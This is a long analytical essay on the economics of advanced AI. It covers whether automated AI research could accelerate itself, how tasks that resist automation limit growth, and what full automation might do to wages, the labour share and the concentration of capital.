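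A more serious problem is that the historical gains came while labs were also using far more computing power for experiments. A loop that ran on software alone would be limited to the chips it already had. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether research labour can compensate for a shortage of experiments, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured computing power in the ordinary way, the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour was about 2.6, so the two were gross substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was close to zero, which would mean that extra research labour could do almost nothing to make up for a shortage of experiments. The second approach seems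 closer to how labs work, since some ideas succeed in small models and fail in large ones. But the data cover only four firms and involve a lot of guesswork, so neither estimate is strong evidence.

### Ten million researchers at once

Standard models also assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Phil Trammell disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), written for Epoch AI, using the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Someone has to identify an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over, and each step can start only after the previous one is finished.

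AI research has the same limitation. Some computations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but do not make each run much shorter. A million AI researchers must also combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's experiments. Copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, which makes repetition more likely.

Trammell proposes treating the ability to divide and combine research as a separate technology. Examples are a simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs together, or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Research effort is then limited by the number of researchers or the number this technology can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. If the technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than the number of AI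 researchers grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research might raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Past growth rates cannot show which of these will happen, because researchers were usually the scarce resource. Unlike a new human researcher, a new copy of an AI system starts with everything the other copies know and needs no years of training. Larger models might also consider combinations of ideas that no single human brain could hold. Trammell expects a large one-off jump in how much research can go on at once, and still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, to see when extra agents stop helping.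 This experiment would be cheap compared with what labs already spend, and forecasters would learn more from it than from another estimate of past progress.

### Data and profits

Research may also need information that only the working economy can supply. Trammell and Korinek point out that language models improved quickly because the internet already held a vast amount of human writing. Much of what people learn at work never reaches the internet. If further progress required data on how a hospital ward or a chemical plant runs, millions of virtual researchers would soon have to wait for the economy to generate it. Research would then grow roughly in line with output, as in the model at the start of this section, rather than with effective compute. Simulations and automated laboratories could relax this limit in some fields, but in others, such as medicine, the slow step is observing what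 happens to patients.

Some growth theorists doubt that firms would pay for research fast enough to make growth explode, even if it were possible. In models of creative destruction, an innovator earns profits only until somebody else develops something better. If innovations came faster and faster, that period would shrink towards zero and firms would stop investing in research. Growth therefore settles at a rate slow enough for each innovation to recover its cost, and cheaper research need not change that rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones even constructed a case in which partial automation slows growth. In their example, innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only one, which cuts short the profits from the other.

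The cap applies to research that firms pay for out of temporary monopoly profits. A government that wanted a military advantage, or a lab that used its own discoveries internally, might continue the research anyway. Trammell adds that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to found a rival company, which in some growth models would speed up innovation considerably. So competition between innovators could restrain growth in many industries, but the shortage of experiments or data is a stronger reason to expect limits in AI research itself.

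### Has the loop begun?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The underlying index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

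METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. This guess matters more than the doubling but is harder to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Estimates of the speed-up also vary with the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across analyses, and only 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers.

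Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, about when labs began to train models to reason at length before answering. METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025 too. The later acceleration differs in that it started from the already faster pace and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to its continuing over the next year.

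None of this shows that the process can sustain itself. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in staff or computing power, and both have been growing rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that, for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual figure since the launch of coding agents at about 9 per cent, though it appeared to be rising. They published this in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and in a note for METR (2026) two of them called the calibration very loose and a first draft.

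The 9 per cent figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and those reports vary widely. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about twofold and fourfold from two sources, both of which urged caution. Anthropic has also reported merging eight times as much code as before, but merging more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The explosion condition is about whether it compounds, and the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that it had not yet begun to do so without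 growing inputs. Given the quality of the data, the gap between 9 and 15 per cent is too small to offer much reassurance about 2027.

### From AI research to GDP

Explosive progress in AI research might not show up in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop in which AI improves AI requires only the narrow kind. AI could become extremely good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimising code, while improving much more slowly at running a construction site or calming an angry customer. Data on those last two kinds of work are scarce, and better algorithms might not make up for that.

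The loop could also stall before it had much effect outside the labs. If AI can improve only some parts of the training process, the parts it cannot improve will eventually limit the whole. Some of the parts it can improve also have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

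AI companies can fund the feedback loop in AI research from their own revenue, even while national output grows at its usual rate. As models improve, a company earns more and buys more chips. Ordinary GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that AI research has not accelerated, and a doubling in the pace of AI research does little to predict next year's GDP.

In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI's direct contribution to output growth is the share of production work it does (f_Y) times the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose effective compute doubles every year, a continuous growth rate of about 69 per cent. If AI does 1 per cent of the work in production, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. If it does 5 per cent, it adds about 3.5 points, which is more than the present regime's entire growth rate. But this calculation holds only if AI's work keeps its share of the value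 of output as it becomes abundant. If the price of that work collapses, as the price of steel would in Binder's automated economy, its contribution to growth will shrink too.

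## How much do tasks that resist automation slow growth?

As machines make something cheaper, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on it, and each further improvement adds less to output. If AI made thinking almost free, growth would soon depend on the tasks AI still could not do. Economists call such tasks weak links. They are essential to production but slow to improve, so they limit total output however productive everything else becomes. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals, or O-rings, brittle. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the journal editor Timothy Taylor, traces the theory to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer that the accident partly inspired.

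Computers are the main precedent. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Electrification, the combustion engine and the internet did not lift long-run American growth above its usual 2 per cent a year either. In slides for a talk with the same title, Jones allows for a gloomier reading, in which those inventions only kept growth from slowing and AI will do the same for a while.

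### Infinite productivity at some tasks

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford, have worked out the argument in the most detail in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They ask how much output would rise if one set of tasks became infinitely productive while everything else stayed the same.

Let X be the amount of work done on those tasks and Z the amount done on all others. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, output Y is given by

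1/Y = a/X + b/Z

where a and b measure how important each group is. In competitive markets, the first group's share of GDP, s, equals a/X divided by 1/Y. So a/X makes up a fraction s of the right-hand side, and b/Z makes up the remaining 1 − s. If X becomes infinite, a/X vanishes and only b/Z is left. The new value of 1/Y is therefore 1 − s times the old one, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The same steps for any elasticity σ below one give

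new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows new output as a multiple of old output.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 per cent of GDP) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one-third of GDP) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
| 95 per cent of GDP | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited free software would make the economy less than 1 per cent richer. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Infinite productivity at all cognitive work would raise GDP by 19 per cent (their draft gives 18). Conversable Economist also reports a 19 per cent gain from Jones's published essay, but there cognitive work makes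 up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19 per cent if σ is 0.2 and 35 per cent if σ is 0.3.

If the 19 per cent gain came within ten years, it would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the American rate for that decade. The calculation also leaves out the people who used to do the cognitive work. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the labour there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48 per cent.

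### How much past growth came from automation?

The formula describes a fixed list of automated tasks, but the list has been growing for two centuries. To measure how much this contributed, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which firms give each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches at the moment when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. In symbols,

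TFP growth = baseline + (capital share) × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline is what the economy would gain if machines improved at each task only as fast as workers do.

American government statistics supply most of the data, for private business as a whole from 1950 to 2023 and for agriculture and four narrower industries. Because these statistics don't record which tasks firms had automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector, all of which people could in principle do. They then asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By its estimates, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over an average of 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

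When workers concentrate on fewer tasks, the productivity of labour (B in the earlier notation) rises by 1.7/(1 − σ), or about 2.4 per cent a year. The statistics imply that B grew by 2.3 per cent a year, so automation accounts for all of that growth and the baseline is −0.1 per cent. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital's average share of income was 35 per cent, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers.

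One step in this reasoning assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

They then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become ever cheaper and less important. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42 per cent, and private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its TFP growth. If automation had instead stopped in 1987, the loss by 2017 would have been at least 20 per cent in computer manufacturing, 50 per cent in retail and software, and 57 per cent in motor vehicles.

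The 87 per cent depends on both σ and ChatGPT's estimates of automation. With a σ of 0.1 it falls to 57 per cent, and with 0.5 it rises to 134 per cent, which means that TFP would have shrunk. The dependence on ChatGPT is more serious. If firms automated tasks at only half the rate it reported, the minimum gap between machine and worker improvement drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the draft gives no figure for the loss of growth. At half the rate, machines would have done 64 per cent of the tasks in 2023 instead of 81. A chatbot could easily be wrong by that much about how automated American business was in 1957. With a minimum gap of only 0.1, the method can't establish whether automation mattered much or little.

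The answer also depends on how automation's contribution to growth is defined. The contribution is zero if only the moment when a task switches from people to machines counts. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts it at "around half" of past growth. Jones and Tonetti's task lists also include only work that already existed at the start of the period. The lists therefore cover a tractor steered by satellite, as a new way to till the soil, but omit the new kinds of work that Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasise.

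### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. People spend part of output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines and, more slowly, workers. As machines improve, they take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti set λ/β, which reflects how hard ideas are to find, to the economy-wide estimate of one-third.

The first simulation continues the trends in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without any acceleration.

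In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and reaches almost 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But the simulated economy initially grows at 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate, so the simulation is a better guide to how long the process would take once it began, roughly 40 years, than to when it would happen.

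What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks. The table gives the results for the first simulation.

| The last tasks | Capital's eventual share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do everything | 100 per cent | Explosive |
| People's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | About 36 per cent | 19 per cent a year, approached very slowly |
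| People always do 3 per cent of tasks | Zero | About 0.5 per cent a year |

In the last row, machines do 97 per cent of the tasks, yet their owners end up with nothing because income goes to the scarce input. Here that is human work, as it would be in a bakery with too many ovens. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at that work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* derives the same idea from William Baumol's "cost disease", in which essential activities that are hard to improve tend to absorb more and more spending.

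Growth in the first simulation is almost identical in all three cases for the next 75 years, so today's growth figures cannot be used to tell which case is right. Past automation cannot be used either, because the history that Jones and Tonetti fitted covers only automation's rise from 33 to 81 per cent, and they chose how the three cases continue from there for illustration.

The results have also changed between versions. The January slides for Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) used a σ of 0.5. In those slides, continuing past trends made income 19 per cent higher by 2060, and growth exploded in the middle case too, after roughly 180 years. In the March draft, σ was 0.3, the gain by 2060 was 13 per cent and the middle case no longer exploded. Growth in the fast simulation moved in the other direction, from 9.6 per cent in 2040 in the March draft to 13 per cent in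 the slides Jones presented in May. In July, the blog Bayesian Investor cited the same 13 per cent and a σ of 0.2, although a lower σ on its own should make growth slower. The general result, that past trends lead to a slow acceleration, has changed less than any particular number.

### Bottlenecks within research

Research also has weak links. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests asking how much faster a task would go with more intelligence, and what else becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models this question by treating research in any field as a set of complementary tasks. In the model, a lab with a fixed budget assigns each task to a machine or a person, whichever costs less.

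When machines become slightly better at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by the percentage improvement times the machines' share of the research budget. If a lab spends a fifth of its budget on machines, including microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, making them 10 per cent better would speed up its research by about 2 per cent. As the machines improve further, their share of the budget falls, so each improvement helps less.

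The model also implies a limit. If machines became infinitely good at a share γ of research tasks, research would go

(1/(1 − γ))^(1/(1 − σ))

times as fast as it would with people alone. At σ = 0.3, perfect machines for half of the tasks would make research 2.7 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require them to do 80 per cent. The exponent is larger than in the formula for GDP because the lab can move the money it saves to the tasks that people still do.

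The share of tasks that AI can take over differs greatly between fields. AI can help work out the structure of a protein when designing a cancer drug, but someone then has to test compounds in cells, animals and finally patients. An economist working with confidential census data has to wait for the government to approve the project. Writing software involves fewer steps like these, so AI could make software research many times faster while leaving drug development nearly as slow as before.

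### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. A large part of that dispute is about how much weak links, the tasks that resist automation, would slow growth.

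Growth can be fast even if σ is low. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, automation raises the productivity of labour by x/(1 − σ) per cent a year, where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 only raises the multiplier 1/(1 − σ) from 1.1 to 2, while x could change far more.

| Tasks automated per year (x) | Yearly gain in labour productivity at σ = 0.3 | Years until people do 1 per cent of tasks instead of 19 |
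|---|---|---|
| 1.7 per cent (private business since 1950) | 2.4 per cent | 173 |
| 4.2 per cent (computer manufacturing) | 6 per cent | 70 |
| 20 per cent (for illustration) | 29 per cent | 15 |

Output can match the last row only if machines multiply or improve fast enough to do all the extra work, and a shortage of capital could easily prevent that in the early years. But weak links slow growth only until they are automated, so they slow it for long only if automation is slow.

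This also reconciles the weak-link argument with the low thresholds for explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues found. At σ = 0.3, perfect automation of 13 per cent of GDP would raise output by 6 per cent and no further. With such bottlenecks, the explosive growth they describe would continue only if automation kept advancing quickly.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for at least several decades, such as rewiring an old building, teaching a kindergarten class or sitting up with a confused dementia patient. But Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030, AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these jobs growth requires, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. After that, the weak links in growth would be things like energy rather than labour.

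As the blog says, Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023 and so cover very little of modern AI. But the blog's forecast for robots relies mostly on how quickly AI has improved at cognitive work, and Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that physical work will follow at the same pace. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years to develop since driverless vehicles competed in a 2005 race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

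Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Their incentive to do so should also grow, because people spend more on a task as it becomes scarcer relative to everything else. This is a strong objection to the simulations, but it applies less to the historical record, because firms had the same incentive after 1950 and machines still took over less than 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Automation would speed up a great deal only if targeted research became more effective as well as more profitable.

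Coey also objects that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI improving itself. This omission could matter a great deal for timing, but a feedback loop in AI research would remove weak links elsewhere only if it produced AI that could do the remaining jobs. The model also leaves out digital workers, which firms could add as easily as they now add machines. That omission matters less than it seems, because a digital worker in this model is a machine that does a human task.

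Perhaps Coey's most important objection concerns people who work with AI instead of losing tasks to it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better computers never make people more productive at the tasks people do. If AI helped nurses or electricians get more done, the weak links themselves would improve. If people always do 3 per cent of the tasks, long-run growth equals the rate at which they improve at those tasks, so raising that rate from 0.5 to 2 per cent would raise long-run growth to 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti could answer that a nurse's job is many small tasks, some done by AI and the rest by the nurse. Growth would then again depend on how many of those small tasks only a person can do.

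Nobody has measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, for an economy in which a third of all work is nearly free, so Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of many studies found an average of 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Jones and Tonetti also show that computers' share of income has fallen from 4.3 per cent in about 2000 to 3 per cent, although firms now use far more computing power, which is the pattern expected of gross complements.

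In the same data, the share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, so for a few years new uses for computers outpaced the fall in their price. The estimates also all come from economies in which the mix of tasks changed slowly. If everything else became almost free, people might find ways around a shortage of human work, for example by buying goods that require less of it. At σ = 0.75, the gain from automating cognitive work would be 238 per cent instead of 19. A value that high is possible, but it is above all three estimates, so there is currently little evidence for it.

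## What would happen to wages and the labour share?

Fast growth need not reach people who live on wages. When machines and workers are gross substitutes, the labour share falls towards zero as machines accumulate, which sounds like a forecast of falling pay. But a small share of a very large output can exceed today's wage, because

average wage = labour share × output per worker

The average wage rises as long as output per worker grows by a larger factor than the labour share shrinks. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and the labour share is 60 per cent, so the average wage is $60,000. If output per worker rises twentyfold to $2 million and the labour share falls to 5 per cent, the average wage rises by two-thirds to $100,000, and capital's income per worker rises from $40,000 to $1.9 million. If the labour share fell to 2 per cent instead, the average wage would be $40,000, a third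 less than at the start.

### When wages rise, stagnate or fall

The effect on wages depends heavily on how closely machines can replace workers. If they are perfect substitutes, output is AK + BL, and one more worker adds B however many machines there are. The wage therefore equals B and grows only as fast as workers themselves become more productive. Trammell and Korinek compare such robots to immigrants with exactly the same skills as the existing population. Once investors have equipped the immigrants with capital, wages return to their original level.

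If machines are good but imperfect substitutes, they still make workers somewhat more valuable, and wages can rise quickly. With a constant elasticity of substitution above one and no improvement in B, wage growth equals output growth divided by the elasticity. If output grows by 10 per cent a year, wages grow by 5 per cent a year at an elasticity of 2 and by 2 per cent at an elasticity of 5. These are averages, and people whose skills most resemble the machines' can still lose. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, similarly finds that better AI raises wages unless it replaces labour far more easily than the usual estimates suggest, though the model covers a temporary improvement in technology, not full automation.

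Wages can also fall because investors move capital away from the equipment people work with. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, part of the economy uses only robots and the rest combines people with equipment. If robots become twice as productive, investors withdraw equipment from the workers' part of the economy until it is scarce enough to match the doubled return on robots. If equipment earns a third of income there, each worker ends up with 65 per cent less of it, and the wage falls by 29 per cent. To prevent the fall, workers' own productivity would have to grow at least half as fast as the robots'.

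Land and other natural resources make things worse for workers, who must share a fixed supply with a growing stock of machines. Suppose land keeps a constant 5 per cent of income and all technical progress goes into machines. Wages then rise only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 20, which is one divided by land's share. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, wages fall slowly, by about a fifth for a hundredfold rise in output.

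### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do every task people can. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines become able to do more demanding tasks each year.

Automation raises wages while machines are plentiful. If automation outpaces the supply of machines, workers and machines become interchangeable, and a person's work is worth no more than the machine time it saves. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

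In the simulations, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. Each unit of capital produces half its own value a year. Subtracting 10 per cent for wear and the 4 per cent return people need before they will wait to consume leaves 36 per cent. People's assumed reluctance to consume much less now than later halves that figure. If some tasks always remain for people, long-run wage growth depends on how fast machines take over the others.

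| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent a year |
| 9 per cent | 18 per cent a year |
| 14 per cent | 8 per cent a year |
| More than 18 per cent | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation helps workers up to a rate of 9 per cent a year and hurts them beyond that. If machines eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within 5, the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the 20-year case, wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, and output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. In the five-year case, wages collapse after about three years. The simulations' starting values imply that the wage ends up about 64 per cent below its initial level. It then stays there because the model includes no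 technical progress apart from automation.

The fall in wages need not be permanent. In a fourth simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to grow again around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make labour scarce. Natural resources are a more lasting constraint on wages. When Korinek and Suh assume that these resources earn 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even if automation continues at its traditional pace.

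Trammell and Korinek (Anton Korinek is an author of both papers) think the initial rise in wages is robust, because automation currently works like an improvement in labour. They are less sure about the later fall, because its size depends on a number that economists cannot estimate from today's data. If the formula 1/Y = 1/AK + 1/BL fits the economy now, it fits equally well when the work people do is twice as important and people are twice as productive at it, since the twos cancel. After full automation the twos multiply instead, and the wage is 4B rather than B. The model shows that the process behind two centuries of rising wages could also make them fall, but the 64 per cent figure deserves little weight.

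### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about total wages but an equally bleak one about the labour share. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing, whether people or machines do it. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity without holding anything else back. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, design and possibly academic economics.

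If AI can do any job given enough computing, and computing keeps growing, machines will eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may be left to people, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. In both cases, a person's work is worth no more than the computing needed to replace it. If replacing an accountant for a year takes $80,000 worth of computing, no firm will pay an accountant more than that. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing always has other valuable uses, but they stop rising with output.

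The labour share falls towards zero because computing capacity can keep growing while the number of brains is limited. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, so eight billion brains perform roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ calculations a second today. If it doubled every ten months, as the capacity of Nvidia's chips has, it would overtake the human total in 11 to 19 years. The labour share could then be at most half, and it would keep falling.

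Total wages nevertheless stay above their level before AGI. Restrepo imagines moving a small group of workers into a zone without AI, where they would produce and earn what they did before. If the AI economy paid them less, moving them would raise total output. An efficient economy has no such unused gains, so their wages must be at least as high as before.

This argument works only if people need nothing except their own labour. Workers in the zone would also want ovens, tractors and land, and would have to compete with the AI economy for them. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, a year's use of capital costs about three times as much after the collapse as at the start, which is why wages can fall there but not in Restrepo's model. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when other resources are scarce, but adds that the combined income from wages and those resources would still rise. This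 would protect a farmer who owned the farm, but perhaps not the workers employed there.

The transition could be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by algorithms instead, an occupation can pay a premium until software can do the last of its tasks, at which point the premium disappears suddenly.

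### Work that people want from people

The most familiar argument for a lasting labour share comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which the share need not fall if new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones. According to Trammell and Korinek, David Autor and colleagues found in 2024 that new kinds of work had partly made up for past automation. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for instance, involves deciding what one wants, typing, reading the answer and judging it. New tasks can therefore support wages for a long time, but not once machines have every human ability.

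People might keep some jobs that machines could do, because customers want a human to do them. Trammell and Korinek mention Korinek's conjecture that people will remain in demand for childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI. Korinek and Suh find that wages would keep growing after full automation became technically possible if there were enough such jobs.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, gives the fullest version of this argument in *What will be scarce?*. He describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that are worth more because a person provided them. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. Imas expects the same to happen with whatever AI makes cheap. He cites an estimate that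 rising incomes accounted for more than three-quarters of past shifts of this kind, and changes in relative prices for only about a quarter. Rich households already spend disproportionately on restaurants, entertainment and education.

Imas also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and that of a print made with AI by 21 per cent. Art is a favourable case, however, because buyers care less about who made many other products, such as antibiotics. Imas replies that the human part can be one task in an otherwise automated service, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis.

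Labour's share of income would roughly equal the share of all spending that went on human work if machines made everything else without human help. If that share were 20 per cent and output were ten times as high as today, the average wage would more than triple. This is compatible with Imas's claim that labour's share may shrink but will remain substantial, at least in rich countries.

Trammell doubts that the share would stay so high. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026, he imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that automation would soon give people enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, machines supplied thousands of new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell expects AI to do the same, though he thinks it could go either way.

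Restrepo questions whether the preference for human workers is as strong as it looks. A patient who could consult a tireless team of superhuman specialists might not insist on a human therapist. Imas concedes that nobody has the data to settle this, because it would require knowing how much more people will pay for a human in each service. Without such data, labour shares of 20 per cent and 1 per cent are both plausible under full automation.

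### Who owns the machines

If the labour share does fall close to zero, people's incomes will depend on what they own and what governments redistribute. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a widely discussed essay by Trammell and Patel from December 2025, starts from an argument the French economist Thomas Piketty made in 2013. He argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, short of wars or strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because labour became relatively scarce as the rich accumulated capital, so wages rose and returns fell. But that correction disappears once machines can replace workers.

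They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect the coefficient to go above 0.75, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which contribute nothing to an automated economy, and 42 per cent of Americans own no shares at all.

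Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families both earn 20 per cent a year on their capital, and one reinvests all of it while the other spends half. The first family's wealth grows by 20 per cent a year and the second's by 10, so the ratio between them doubles every eight years. Higher returns for the rich would speed this up. Fast-growing companies increasingly stay private, so small investors cannot buy shares in them, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent to 19 per cent since 2000.

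Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They acknowledge that it would be costly and hard to enforce. When capital drives growth, a tax that discourages saving lowers the growth rate itself. Investors can also move their capital abroad. At a 5 per cent return, an investor who puts all new investment abroad needs about a decade to hold twice as much there as at home, but at 100 per cent this takes a year. In January 2026 they added that a flat tax on consumption, returned to everyone in equal sums, would avoid distorting choices in a simple economy of this kind, though ownership would still become concentrated.

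The essay drew quick criticism. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, addresses its claims that labour's share will go to zero and that a global capital tax is then almost the only remedy. Albrecht objects that the argument conflates separate matters, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects more generally that economists debating AI often rely on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd. Of the two claims, the one about labour's share is more vulnerable, since it requires people to spend almost nothing on human work. If Imas is right that people will keep spending on it, wages will continue to spread income widely.

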